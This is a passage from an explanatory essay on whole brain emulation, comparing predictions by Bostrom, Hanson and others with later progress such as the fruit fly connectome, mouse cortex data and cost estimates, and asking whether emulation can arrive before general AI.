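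Bostrom made a similar prediction in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He thought emulation needed no deep theoretical breakthrough, but that work on it would probably lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows principles from the brain, before it produced even a crude emulation. He considered this bad because people could build such a system without fully understanding it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, extends the argument to partial emulations. It argues that weak ones would still be far from the goal, and that AI developers would probably take over powerful ones.

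Hanson doubted that looking inside a brain would help AI much. He compared it to trying to learn how to write a program by reading someone else's tangled machine code, which can be very hard. This is a fair answer to people who expect a scan to reveal the secret of intelligence, but a weaker one to Christiano, because AI researchers might need only one or two good ideas from the brain.

Artificial neural networks might also need very little of the brain's detail. A general AI only has to be competent, but an emulation has to reproduce a particular person, including their memories and skills, so workshop participants thought it would have to track at least the firing of individual neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom placed artificial neural networks at about the level of the table's top row, which needs one ten-billionth of the computing power of a model that includes the brain's chemistry. If networks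 that simple could learn to do most of what people do, we could infer hardly anything about the difficulty of AI from the difficulty of copying a brain.

### Was DQN brain-inspired AI?

DeepMind's Atari program borrowed from neuroscience. Mnih and colleagues traced its convolutional layers to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, where each cell responds to a small patch of the scene. They also compared experience replay with the hippocampus, a part of the brain that seems to replay recent experiences during rest.

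Even so, DQN was weak evidence for Bostrom's prediction. He expected new knowledge from emulation research to speed up AI, but the neuroscience behind DQN was old. Hubel and Wiesel did their main experiments around 1960. DQN used no brain scans or wiring diagrams, so DeepMind could have built it even if nobody had ever tried to map a brain. Its training method, backpropagation, came from mathematics and computing, and neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain does anything similar.

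DQN was better evidence that a network can work without biological detail. Its units computed simple sums and ignored the timing of nerve impulses and the chemistry of synapses, yet the network learned to play dozens of games from the screen. This was far from general intelligence, but supporters of emulation should have counted it as weak evidence against the idea that copying the brain was the easier route.

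### Emulation in 2025 and 2026

Emulation research has made its greatest progress with the fruit fly. In October 2024, scientists from 127 institutions published a complete connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult fly's brain, which has just under 140,000 neurons. The first connectome, published in 1986, was of a worm with about 300 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring to build a simulation in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding.

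This is impressive for a model that treats nearly all neurons as identical apart from their connections, but it is not yet an emulated fly. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* proposes a stricter test, in which a simulated worm should react to a poke or a light as a real one would and keep behaving like a worm instead of becoming less accurate over time.

Researchers have mapped only a small part of the mouse brain at this level of detail. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing roughly half a billion synapses. It also published recordings of some 75,000 neurons, made while the mouse watched films. Members of the project also trained an artificial network on recordings from mice that could predict how neurons would respond to new films. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, that network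 is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it matches the neurons' responses without reproducing the causes inside the brain.

Later that year the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer. They built the model from data on cell types and their typical connections, so it is not a copy of any individual mouse's cortex.

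The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a review of the whole field, found that nobody had recorded the activity of any animal's full brain at the level of single neurons. It named the shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the likeliest obstacles to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. They were right to worry about scanning but overestimated the problem of computing power. Still, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists can now record tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago.

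Zanichelli and colleagues thought a faithful emulation of the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons might be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Larger brains are much harder. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. The images would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to check the software's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron.

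The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,000 in 1986 and could approach $1 by 2030, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report. At $1 per neuron, mapping the wiring of a human brain would cost about $86 billion, and the wiring alone does not show how each synapse behaves.

General AI models had meanwhile learned to write working software and prove new theorems, although no one had emulated a fly. Their designers used text, large computers and a loose idea of a neuron that is older than DQN. Brain maps contributed almost nothing, so the models did not come from the spillover that Bostrom had feared either. So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI, since the software that traces neurons through brain scans relies on deep learning. Sandberg and Bostrom had mentioned in 2008 that powerful AI might speed up emulation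 in this way.

People who still hope for emulation now ask whether it can arrive in time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent memo, considers when emulation might come relative to superintelligence and whether it could make the transition safer. One reader commented under Hanson's post on ems and research that it is "past time to declare that this post has aged badly". The post could still be right that emulation would come first if general models stall short of Hanson's standard, near-human competence at almost every economically important mental task. They would have to stay stalled while researchers went from an unfinished fly emulation to emulating a human brain, which has roughly a million times as many neurons.
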